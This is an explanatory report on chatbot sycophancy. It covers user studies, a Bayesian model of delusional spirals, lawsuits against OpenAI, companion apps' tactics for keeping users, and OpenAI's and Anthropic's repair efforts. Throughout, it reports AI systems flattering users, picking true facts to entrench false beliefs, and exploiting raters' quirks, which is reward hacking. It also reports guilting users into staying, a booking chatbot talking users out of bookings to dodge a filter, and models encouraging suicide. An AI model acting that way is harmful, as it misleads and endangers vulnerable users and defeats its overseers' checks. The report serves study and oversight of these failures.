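OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer experiment than most, asking 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

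On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also saw slightly less of other people. All nine groups used the chatbot so, as the researchers point out, the season or the holidays might explain either change.

Random assignment makes comparisons between the groups firmer. The differences were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used a voice finished less lonely than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and a little less dependent on it. People given personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but less dependent. Adjusting for time weakens the comparison somewhat, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice.

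Heavier users ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores, and this finding worried people most. But participants chose how long to talk. A woman whose marriage broke down in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer because of the breakup, and the figures would look the same as if the chatbot had isolated her.

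Most participants also used the chatbot far less than the people in the delusion cases did. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The study did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people, so it did not test the effects of sycophancy.

### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied how sycophantic the AI was. They first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told users that they had acted well. On average, the models did this 49 per cent more often than humans did.

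Part of the test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of plainly dubious actions, such as a person lying about when they had sent some documents.

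The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that was either critical or about as approving as the commercial models. All participants then rated on seven-point scales how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

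| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, approving v critical reply | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the stated author | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was about half as large when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the quarrel than the chatbot did. A warm tone made no significant difference. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval.

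People also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to return for similar advice. This is direct evidence that people reward answers that mislead them, an assumption behind much of the worry about user feedback.

These experiments did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because participants often read the neutral replies the researchers tried as approval. The figures therefore measure the difference between hearing "you were right" and hearing "you were wrong", and part of that difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may have been badly advised or may have owed no apology. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of worse judgement, because the forum had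 already given a verdict on them. The researchers took all the measurements straight afterwards and did not check whether people later made up.

### How true facts can build a false belief

A single answer moved people by a point or two. A delusional spiral involves hundreds of answers, and Chandra and colleagues, most of them at MIT, built a mathematical model of how the effects of those answers could add up. The user in their model is an ideal reasoner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She can still fall into a spiral, so careless thinking isn't necessary for one.

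Take a man who suspects that his former employer is having him followed. He thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Every evening he describes his day to a chatbot, which picks out one true detail that supports his suspicion. It mentions the van that passed his house twice, but not the plumber's name painted on its side. The man judges each detail to be 1.5 times as likely if he is being followed as if he is not. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule tells him to multiply his odds by it every time:

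new odds = old odds × 1.5

His odds start at 1 to 1. After ten details they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1.

| Details heard | Odds that he is being followed | His confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

Every detail was true and he did the sums correctly. But he wrongly treated the ten details as a fair sample of his days, when the chatbot had picked them because they fitted.

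The paper's simulations use the same ratio. In each round the user states an opinion, chosen at random according to how strongly she believes it. The chatbot looks at two true facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the falsehood. An impartial chatbot passes on one of them at random, so 40 per cent of what she hears favours the falsehood. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot passes on whichever fact supports the opinion she has just stated. If that opinion is false, the chatbot can support it unless both facts point to the truth, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the time, so 64 per cent of what she hears favours the falsehood. With ten facts to choose from, it would find support more than 99 per cent of the time.

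The same chatbot supports the true opinion when the user states that one, and it has no aim of convincing her of anything. With these numbers, most of the facts she hears favour the truth while her confidence in the falsehood is below about 71 per cent, and most favour the falsehood above that. If she starts at 50 per cent, she passes that level once she has heard three more misleading facts than accurate ones. Two users who ask the same chatbot the same question can therefore become certain of opposite answers because of small chance differences in the facts they hear early on.

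Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always invented facts to please the user. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this outcome rarer, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

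Warning the user also helped, but it did not solve the problem. A user who knew exactly how the truthful chatbot selected its facts would give each confirming fact a likelihood ratio of only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3. Ten in a row would still raise her confidence in the belief from 50 to 94 per cent, because even a biased chatbot with only two facts to choose from each time would seldom find ten in a row that supported a false belief. In the paper, the warned user has to infer how sycophantic the chatbot is during the conversation. When the chatbot could invent facts, she was most at risk from moderate sycophancy, since she could recognise one that agreed with everything. When it could only select true facts, her risk kept rising with its sycophancy. The truthful chatbot also misled her more often than the one that could invent facts, probably because selection among real facts is harder to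 notice. This fits the cases of Torres and Brooks, whose suspicions did not protect them.

Some people could resist a flattering chatbot better than Chandra and colleagues' ideal reasoner, which the paper describes as an upper limit on human resistance. The simulated user, even when warned, never asks a relative for advice or closes the app, and a real person who stubbornly ignores the chatbot cannot spiral at all. The model also leaves out emotion, which may matter more than evidence. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that feeling understood may itself lead someone to trust a chatbot, whatever belief the chatbot is validating. The model does show that flattery can produce a confident false belief even when the chatbot never lies and the user reasons correctly. How often real spirals develop this way is unknown.

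### Severe illness and death

The *Science* experiments give good evidence that one approving conversation can leave ordinary adults more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise than a critical conversation. They are not evidence about psychosis, because being too sure about a quarrel is not a delusion, and nobody has shown that it leads to delusions.

The clinical evidence is much thinner. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The notes record what doctors suspected, without a comparison group of similar people who never used a chatbot, and someone already developing a delusion can easily bring a chatbot into it. As early as 1919, psychiatrists described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

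There is also evidence that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. That chatbot was built for treatment, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT. But it makes it unlikely that all chatbots affect all patients in the same way.

Sycophancy plausibly makes some delusions worse. According to psychological theories of psychosis, odd ideas are more likely to become delusions when nobody challenges them, and the 19 logs contain many odd ideas that the chatbot praised. It is less clear whether sycophancy can start an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Torres had no psychiatric history, but first episodes of psychosis also happen to people who have never used a chatbot.

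A chatbot's role in a death is even harder to establish, because suicide usually has several causes and no case can be rerun without the chatbot. Adam Raine's full logs might show that ChatGPT encouraged him, and a court might hold OpenAI responsible, but we still might not know whether he would have lived if he had never used it. Researchers cannot test this by assigning suicidal teenagers to use a flattering chatbot. Moore and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations, which would at least let them study people who had not joined a support group or gone to court.

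## Whether the behaviour was unintended: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI attributes ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025 to mistakes in training and testing. Families and nine US states allege that the company built ChatGPT to win users' trust and keep them talking. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial, and much of the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from journalists. Even a court that found ChatGPT had contributed to a death might not establish whether OpenAI intended the behaviour involved.

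### Four states of mind

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that tells bedtime stories, and the children who use it begin to sleep badly. If the owner wanted the children to be tired, he intended the harm. If he wanted long sessions because they increase subscriptions, and launched the chatbot after reading a memo warning that some children would stay up late, he accepted a known risk. If nobody at the company thought about bedtime, although any parent could have warned them, the company was careless.

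Now suppose that the company wants children asleep by eight and trains the chatbot by rewarding it when the bedroom is quiet. It tests the chatbot's stories with a hundred families and finds nothing wrong. Months later it discovers that the chatbot has been telling some children about a monster that hunts by sound, so they lie awake silently. The company did not expect training to produce this behaviour.

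Only this surprise is a pure case of a system acting against its developers' aims. An owner who wanted tired children, or accepted them for the sake of subscriptions, got a result he had chosen. A careless company had never tried to control the behaviour, and a more careful rival could have avoided the harm with methods that everyone already had. The company with the silent children aimed at the right thing and looked for problems, but training still produced behaviour it neither wanted nor expected.

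By April 2025, a developer should have known that a chatbot trained on approval could flatter people heavily, though the developer might not have expected a particular version to do so. Cotra had described sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants in 2023.

The four can also occur together. A company may aim for long sessions without choosing flattery as the means, because the means emerge during training. Within a company, one employee may foresee a harm that the manager who approves the launch has never considered.

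### Evidence that OpenAI did not want the flattery

The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy is the simplest evidence that the behaviour was unintended, though not the strongest, since a company can publish a rule for show. The rule counts for somewhat more because OpenAI says it also uses agreement with the Model Spec as a training signal.

The rollback is better evidence. Version HH had brought more people back each day than its rivals, so a company that wanted flattery to raise return rates had a reason to keep it, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days. By then, however, users were mocking HH in public, and a company that cared only about growth might also have withdrawn it.

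Some staff seem to have been surprised. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had, or was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of psychological distress. The emails are also evidence against the company, because its leaders received them a month before releasing HH, a version that flattered people more.

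OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that OpenAI takes return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. If staff believed this, they were treating the return rate as a proxy for usefulness and were not trying to make anyone dependent. The belief is reasonable for a spreadsheet program but less so for a chatbot that people confide in, because a lonely user may return every night whether or not the conversations help her.

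### Evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk

The return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and managers released HH even though the team responsible for its tone had misgivings. That October, they set a target for more daily users. These facts show that the company wanted engagement, which it does not deny, but not that the managers expected anyone to become ill. The tone team's reported complaints were about HH's manner, not about users' health.

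Gretchen Krueger went further, saying that some of the harm was foreseen. Her tests with questions about suicide and the staff debate about emotional manipulation date from around 2020. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported two later episodes that raised the subject again. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, made threatening remarks to users and told a journalist that it loved him. This led OpenAI staff to discuss how misaligned models might manipulate people. In 2024, outside testers of a new voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, and OpenAI began its first study of users' emotional well-being.

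By 2025 people at OpenAI had foreseen that users might grow attached to a chatbot, and that a chatbot might mishandle a user in crisis. Nobody has produced a document in which they predicted that a new reward based on thumbs-up ratings would make a particular update praise delusions. But the risks they had foreseen gave OpenAI a duty to test for sycophancy, and it launched HH without doing so. The published evidence on HH points mainly to carelessness, and also to real surprise at how strong the flattery was.

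The argument that OpenAI accepted the risk is stronger for the period after the rollback. Altman's public complaint about sycophancy had included GG, yet OpenAI restored it for its other skills. The company may not have known how dangerous GG was for vulnerable people, but it knew that GG flattered users and chose to keep offering it.

### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. Their allegations remain unproven. The suits have the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix, so they are not eight independent investigations.

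Arizona makes the most direct claim about design. Its lawsuit alleges that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", and that it designed ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Attorney General Kris Mayes alleged that OpenAI had engineered the product to maximise compulsive use among minors, citing manipulative design tactics and "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails".

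That sentence contains two different accusations. One is that the company engineered the product for compulsive use, which would be deliberate. The other is that a trained tendency overwhelms the company's own guardrails, which sounds more like a fault, since a company that wanted the tendency would have little reason to build guardrails against it. Both could be true if one team trained for engagement while another tried to limit the damage.

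Other states allege that OpenAI accepted a risk of harm. Nebraska accuses the company of "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful conduct", and Iowa blames an "insatiable hunger to win the AI race", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. In law, recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Idaho alleges a commercial motive, saying that users' trust in and dependence on ChatGPT raised engagement, which brought OpenAI more personal data and more revenue from subscribers and advertisers.

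The states' main charge, however, is that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, summarise the suits as claims about both marketing and design. The marketing claim does not depend on whether OpenAI meant ChatGPT to flatter people. If the flattery was an accident, but the company knew about it and kept advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, the states could still argue that the advertising was deceptive.

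Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in an announcement that they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings". Shanley reports in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman* that the complaint describes a chatbot built to act as a friend or even a romantic partner in order to maximise engagement and subscription revenue.

Attorneys general have also explained sycophancy as an effect of training. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to demand better safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, apparently the same one, describes models that exploit quirks in the people who rate their answers instead of giving better answers.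 This is reward hacking, and it can happen without developers intending to addict users. After receiving the letter, however, the companies could no longer say they were unaware of the problem.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders. Its spokesperson said that "no system can be perfect" but that the company would continue to add safeguards. In the statement quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI did not address whether it had designed ChatGPT for compulsive use.

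Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, used a recent remark by Altman against him. He had told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Altman was openly defending risk-taking, but he was speaking generally, more than a year after HH, and anyone who sells cars or medicines also accepts some risk. The remark does not establish which risks he knew about in April 2025, or whether he thought flattery was worth them.

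### The private suits

The families' lawyers often allege that OpenAI knew what would happen. Tech Justice Law (2025), an advocacy group that represents many of the families, filed a complaint for Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man. The complaint alleges that OpenAI and Altman made ChatGPT addictive and sycophantic, knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis, and that what happened to Irwin "was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case".

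Lawyers can also plead several states of mind at once, since they do not yet know which they can prove. Three of the group's suits from October 2026 allege both negligence (a lack of reasonable care) and deliberate encouragement of suicide, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The complaint in one of them, for Mathias Habib, describes ChatGPT as a platform designed to maximise engagement.

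Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety and failed to warn parents about dangers it knew of. Thubron reports that OpenAI responded, in part, that his death resulted from "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The company also pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The second defence weakens the first, because a company that bans a use has thought of it, and Krueger had tested for it years earlier. OpenAI might mean that it could not have foreseen the particular way Adam used ChatGPT, but his full logs are under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

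The courts have mostly dealt with preliminary questions. California has grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had objected that the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Seeborg ruled that the cases differ enough for both to continue, because whether ChatGPT contributed to her death may be a separate question from whether it contributed to his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether it contributed to either death.

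In November 2026, OpenAI was still contesting whether the law allows some of these claims. It asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a Canadian mass shooting, it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If judges accept these arguments, the cases could end without a ruling on what OpenAI intended. Reports up to early December 2026 mention no verdict in the Raine case or any of the others.

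### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Outsiders can also look for intent by comparing companion apps, because several companies sell similar products. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 200 replies to a user's goodbye from each of six popular apps and counted those that used an emotional tactic to delay the user. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and some tempted the user to stay with a secret or a new selfie. Others ignored the goodbye or described the character grabbing the user's arm.

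| App | Replies that tried to keep the user |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

PolyBuzz and Talkie differ by only four replies in 200, which could easily be chance, but the difference between PolyBuzz, with 118 such replies, and Chai, with 27, is far too large to be chance.

The researchers also tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The tactics increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. A company that measured only engagement would count an angry user's extra messages as a success. But the tactics also made people more likely to say they would leave the app for good, so a company that chose them deliberately may have lost more than it gained.

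Flourish, which presents itself as an app for well-being, shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without pressing them to stay. The differences between apps therefore suggest that something the companies control affects this behaviour, but they don't show what it is or whether anyone chose it for this purpose. One company might instruct its characters to be clingy. Another might start from a model trained on romantic fiction, in which lovers rarely part calmly, or let its users write the characters.

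Chai shows why a company's motive can't be safely inferred from how often its app used these tactics. In a 2023 paper, Chai's researchers described a reward that counted a reply as a failure if the user then left, which should encourage clinging. Yet the app's rate was the lowest of the five that used the tactics at all. The app may have changed since the paper, or the reward may have favoured interesting replies over pleading ones. To learn whether a company meant its characters to cling, an investigator would need the characters' instructions, the training rewards, and any messages in which staff discussed the results. If staff saw the problem in their records and did nothing about it, the company accepted it, whatever its cause.

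### Better training or different incentives

If OpenAI did not expect its training to produce flattery, it needs better methods, such as rewards that do not favour flattery and tests that catch it before release. If managers knew about the flattery and kept it because it brought people back, the company may not use better methods even when it has them, and the remedy is to make flattery less profitable. If the company was careless, it needs some of both remedies, because it must know how to run a test and have a reason to delay a launch when the test goes badly.

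Suppose a company could remove most of the flattery from its chatbot but would lose customers worth $20 million a year. Keeping the flattery saves money if the company expects to pay $5 million a year in damages, but not if courts raise that to $50 million. But no amount of damages will get the flattery removed if the company doesn't know how to do it. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, for example, a filter stopped a booking chatbot from lying about failed bookings, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

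Better training will also not be enough if the company then chooses among its finished models by how many users return. OpenAI's April 2025 update had both problems. Training produced a version that broke the company's own rules, and the A/B test favoured it.

According to Geo News (2026), the eight states are asking for penalties, the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, and court orders to change how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI could pay the money at once, but to obey an order to stop ChatGPT from flattering teenagers, it would need a training method that works.

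## Attempts to repair the behaviour, and their results, since May 2025

OpenAI has been trying to repair the behaviour since it withdrew version HH. Some of its repairs change how it trains the model, while others change only the tests before release, the app, or which model answers. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) in the week of the withdrawal that a quick fix would not fully solve sycophancy, because companies would have to substantially change how they develop and train models.

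### Tests that can stop a release

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and testers' impressions were the only evidence against the version. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

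A blocking test removes some candidate models without changing any of them, and the company chooses among the rest. In the earlier example, five versions flatter users in 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 per cent of their answers. If the company rejected any version above 30 per cent, the version at 30 per cent would win the A/B test. The company would avoid the two worst versions but still release the most flattering one its rule allowed, so how much the released model flatters users depends heavily on where the company sets the limit. OpenAI's announcement did not give a limit.

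The test must also include the kinds of conversation in which the harmful behaviour occurs. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that got normal scores on standard sycophancy questions but encouraged harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

### GPT-5 and the sycophancy score

After using a system prompt as a stopgap in April, OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal.

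OpenAI then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that could draw a sycophantic reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the GPT-5 model that answers most questions scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI has also described this as a fall from 14.5 per cent of replies to under 6 per cent. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies were rarer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary and did not publish the rates behind them. If GPT-4o had flattered users in 20 of every 100 replies, a fall of 69 per cent would still leave about six.

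The method resembles the penalty for agreement that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* later proposed, and it has the same weakness, which is that training can favour whatever kind of flattery the scorer fails to recognise. Suppose a model can answer a weak business plan with gushing praise, with quiet approval that never mentions the flaw, or with frank criticism. Before training, all three are equally likely. The other reward signals give them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The sycophancy scorer recognises only the gushing kind, and takes 0.6 off its reward. Under the reward rule for RLHF, with β = 0.1, training produces these replies:

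| Reply | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gushing praise | 70.5% | 0.6% |
| Quiet approval | 25.9% | 87.6% |
| Frank criticism | 3.5% | 11.8% |

The share of replies that hide the flaw has fallen only from 96 to 88 per cent, although sycophancy has almost disappeared by the scorer's count. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's scorer may be much better than this one. An outsider would need a different scorer to find out whether it is.

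### Break reminders and changes of model in mid-conversation

Three days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced a pop-up that asks users during long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. The reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it does not change the chatbot's replies. A user who believes he is close to a great discovery can dismiss it by pressing "Keep chatting".

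In the same post, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would stop telling users what to do about questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, and would help them weigh the decision instead. Cheng and colleagues had measured that people became less willing to apologise after being told they were right, and the change could prevent that kind of harm.

In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Nick Turley later explained, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that the system chooses a model for each message. If a GPT-4o user writes about something sensitive or emotional, a reasoning model or GPT-5 may answer that message, and GPT-4o may answer later ones.

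False alarms are a problem here, as they are in OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary messages would cause about 10,000 unnecessary switches per million of those messages. Turley issued his statement because users had reacted strongly to the switching.

### The October 2025 update

On 3 October, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5 that it had trained for conversations with people in distress. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to how the model should and shouldn't behave. For example, if a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the model should take his fear seriously and tell him that no aircraft can do that. If a user prefers the chatbot to people, it should encourage him to see people.

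OpenAI measured the results in three ways:

| Kind of conversation | Failures in automated tests, August v October version | Fall in failures in real use, compared with August | Fall in bad replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% v 8% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% v 9% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% v 3% | 80% | 42% |

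The August version cut flattery by about two thirds, but it failed nearly three quarters of the hard cases involving delusions. Training a model not to flatter people is evidently not enough to teach it how to respond when someone is losing touch with reality.

The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did, even though they were comparing the new version with an older model. One possible reason is that OpenAI used its guides both to teach the model and to judge it. Another is that, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two chatbots each fail 10 of 100 conversations, with no overlap. On a test made from the first chatbot's failures, the first would score zero and the second would get full marks, although neither is better overall. The clinicians'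 ratings were also noisy, since they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

### Tests by outsiders

In August 2025, Tim Hua tested how eleven models responded to simulated users with worsening delusions. He had another chatbot, Grok-4, play nine such users and send twelve messages as each. One was a data analyst who noticed a pattern in prime numbers and eventually sold her house to pay for her research. Grok-4 also graded the replies, partly on criteria from a manual for treating psychosis.

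GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. Kimi K2 did not go along with the users' delusions at all. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, and in one conversation it encouraged a user who planned to jump off a mountain to see if he could fly. GPT-4o tended to object only near the end, when users' plans became drastic, so a shorter test would have made it look worse.

Hua is not a psychiatrist, and using the same model to play the patient and grade the answers is a weakness of his test. The ranking also depends on the simulated patient. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in his test but poorly in Spiral-Bench, a similar test with a different kind of simulated user. But the experiment cost about $100, so expense is not a good reason for a company to skip this kind of test.

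Hill and Valentino-DeVries report two more comparisons. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found in October that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. MIT researchers found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better, but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. All these outside tests support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o.

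The evidence supports OpenAI's claims about long conversations less well. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. That month, OpenAI claimed that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

### Personal advice from Claude

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looked for sycophancy in real conversations between users and Claude, the company's chatbot. After removing repeat users from a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, the researchers found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these on whether the chatbot was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

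Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations it graded, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 per cent of the conversations and, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude sometimes agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped the user read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's 5 per cent for GPT-5, because Anthropic graded whole conversations and used a different grader and definition of sycophancy.

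The researchers found that users pushed back in 21 per cent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. If those rates held for every topic, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point (6 per cent of 9 points), so most of the gap between relationships and other topics would need another cause. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of the story.

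To train its next models, Anthropic invented relationship problems in which the user pushes back in the ways that had led Claude to give in. During training, the model wrote two replies to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The company then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It presented the earlier replies to the new models as their own, which makes it harder for them to change course.

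In this test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Anthropic cautions that much else had changed between the two models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training. The test also used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so it does not show that the 25 per cent rate in ordinary relationship conversations halved too.

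### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

A long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 10 per cent after ten replies and 87 per cent after two hundred. The risk per reply can also rise as the conversation goes on. One reason, which Anthropic's test relied on, is that Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. A chatbot that has praised a theory is more likely to praise it again later in the same chat.

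Another reason is that the model may stop behaving like an assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using three openly available models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each one. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it writes, and averaged them for each character.

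The largest difference among the characters ran from sober professionals, such as consultants and reviewers, to fantastical figures such as ghosts and bards. The model's normal manner lay close to the professional extreme. The researchers defined a direction in the space of activations, which they called the Assistant Axis:

axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations as the other characters

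A reply's position along this axis is a single number that measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end. The models became more likely to take on other identities, and when pushed further they often wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. Many transcripts of delusional spirals have a similar style, although the study did not include ChatGPT.

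Requests for code or practical instructions kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted further from the assistant end over many turns and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. The subject of a conversation therefore matters as well as its length. Spending six hours on a spreadsheet with a chatbot is probably much less risky in this respect than spending six hours asking it whether it is conscious.

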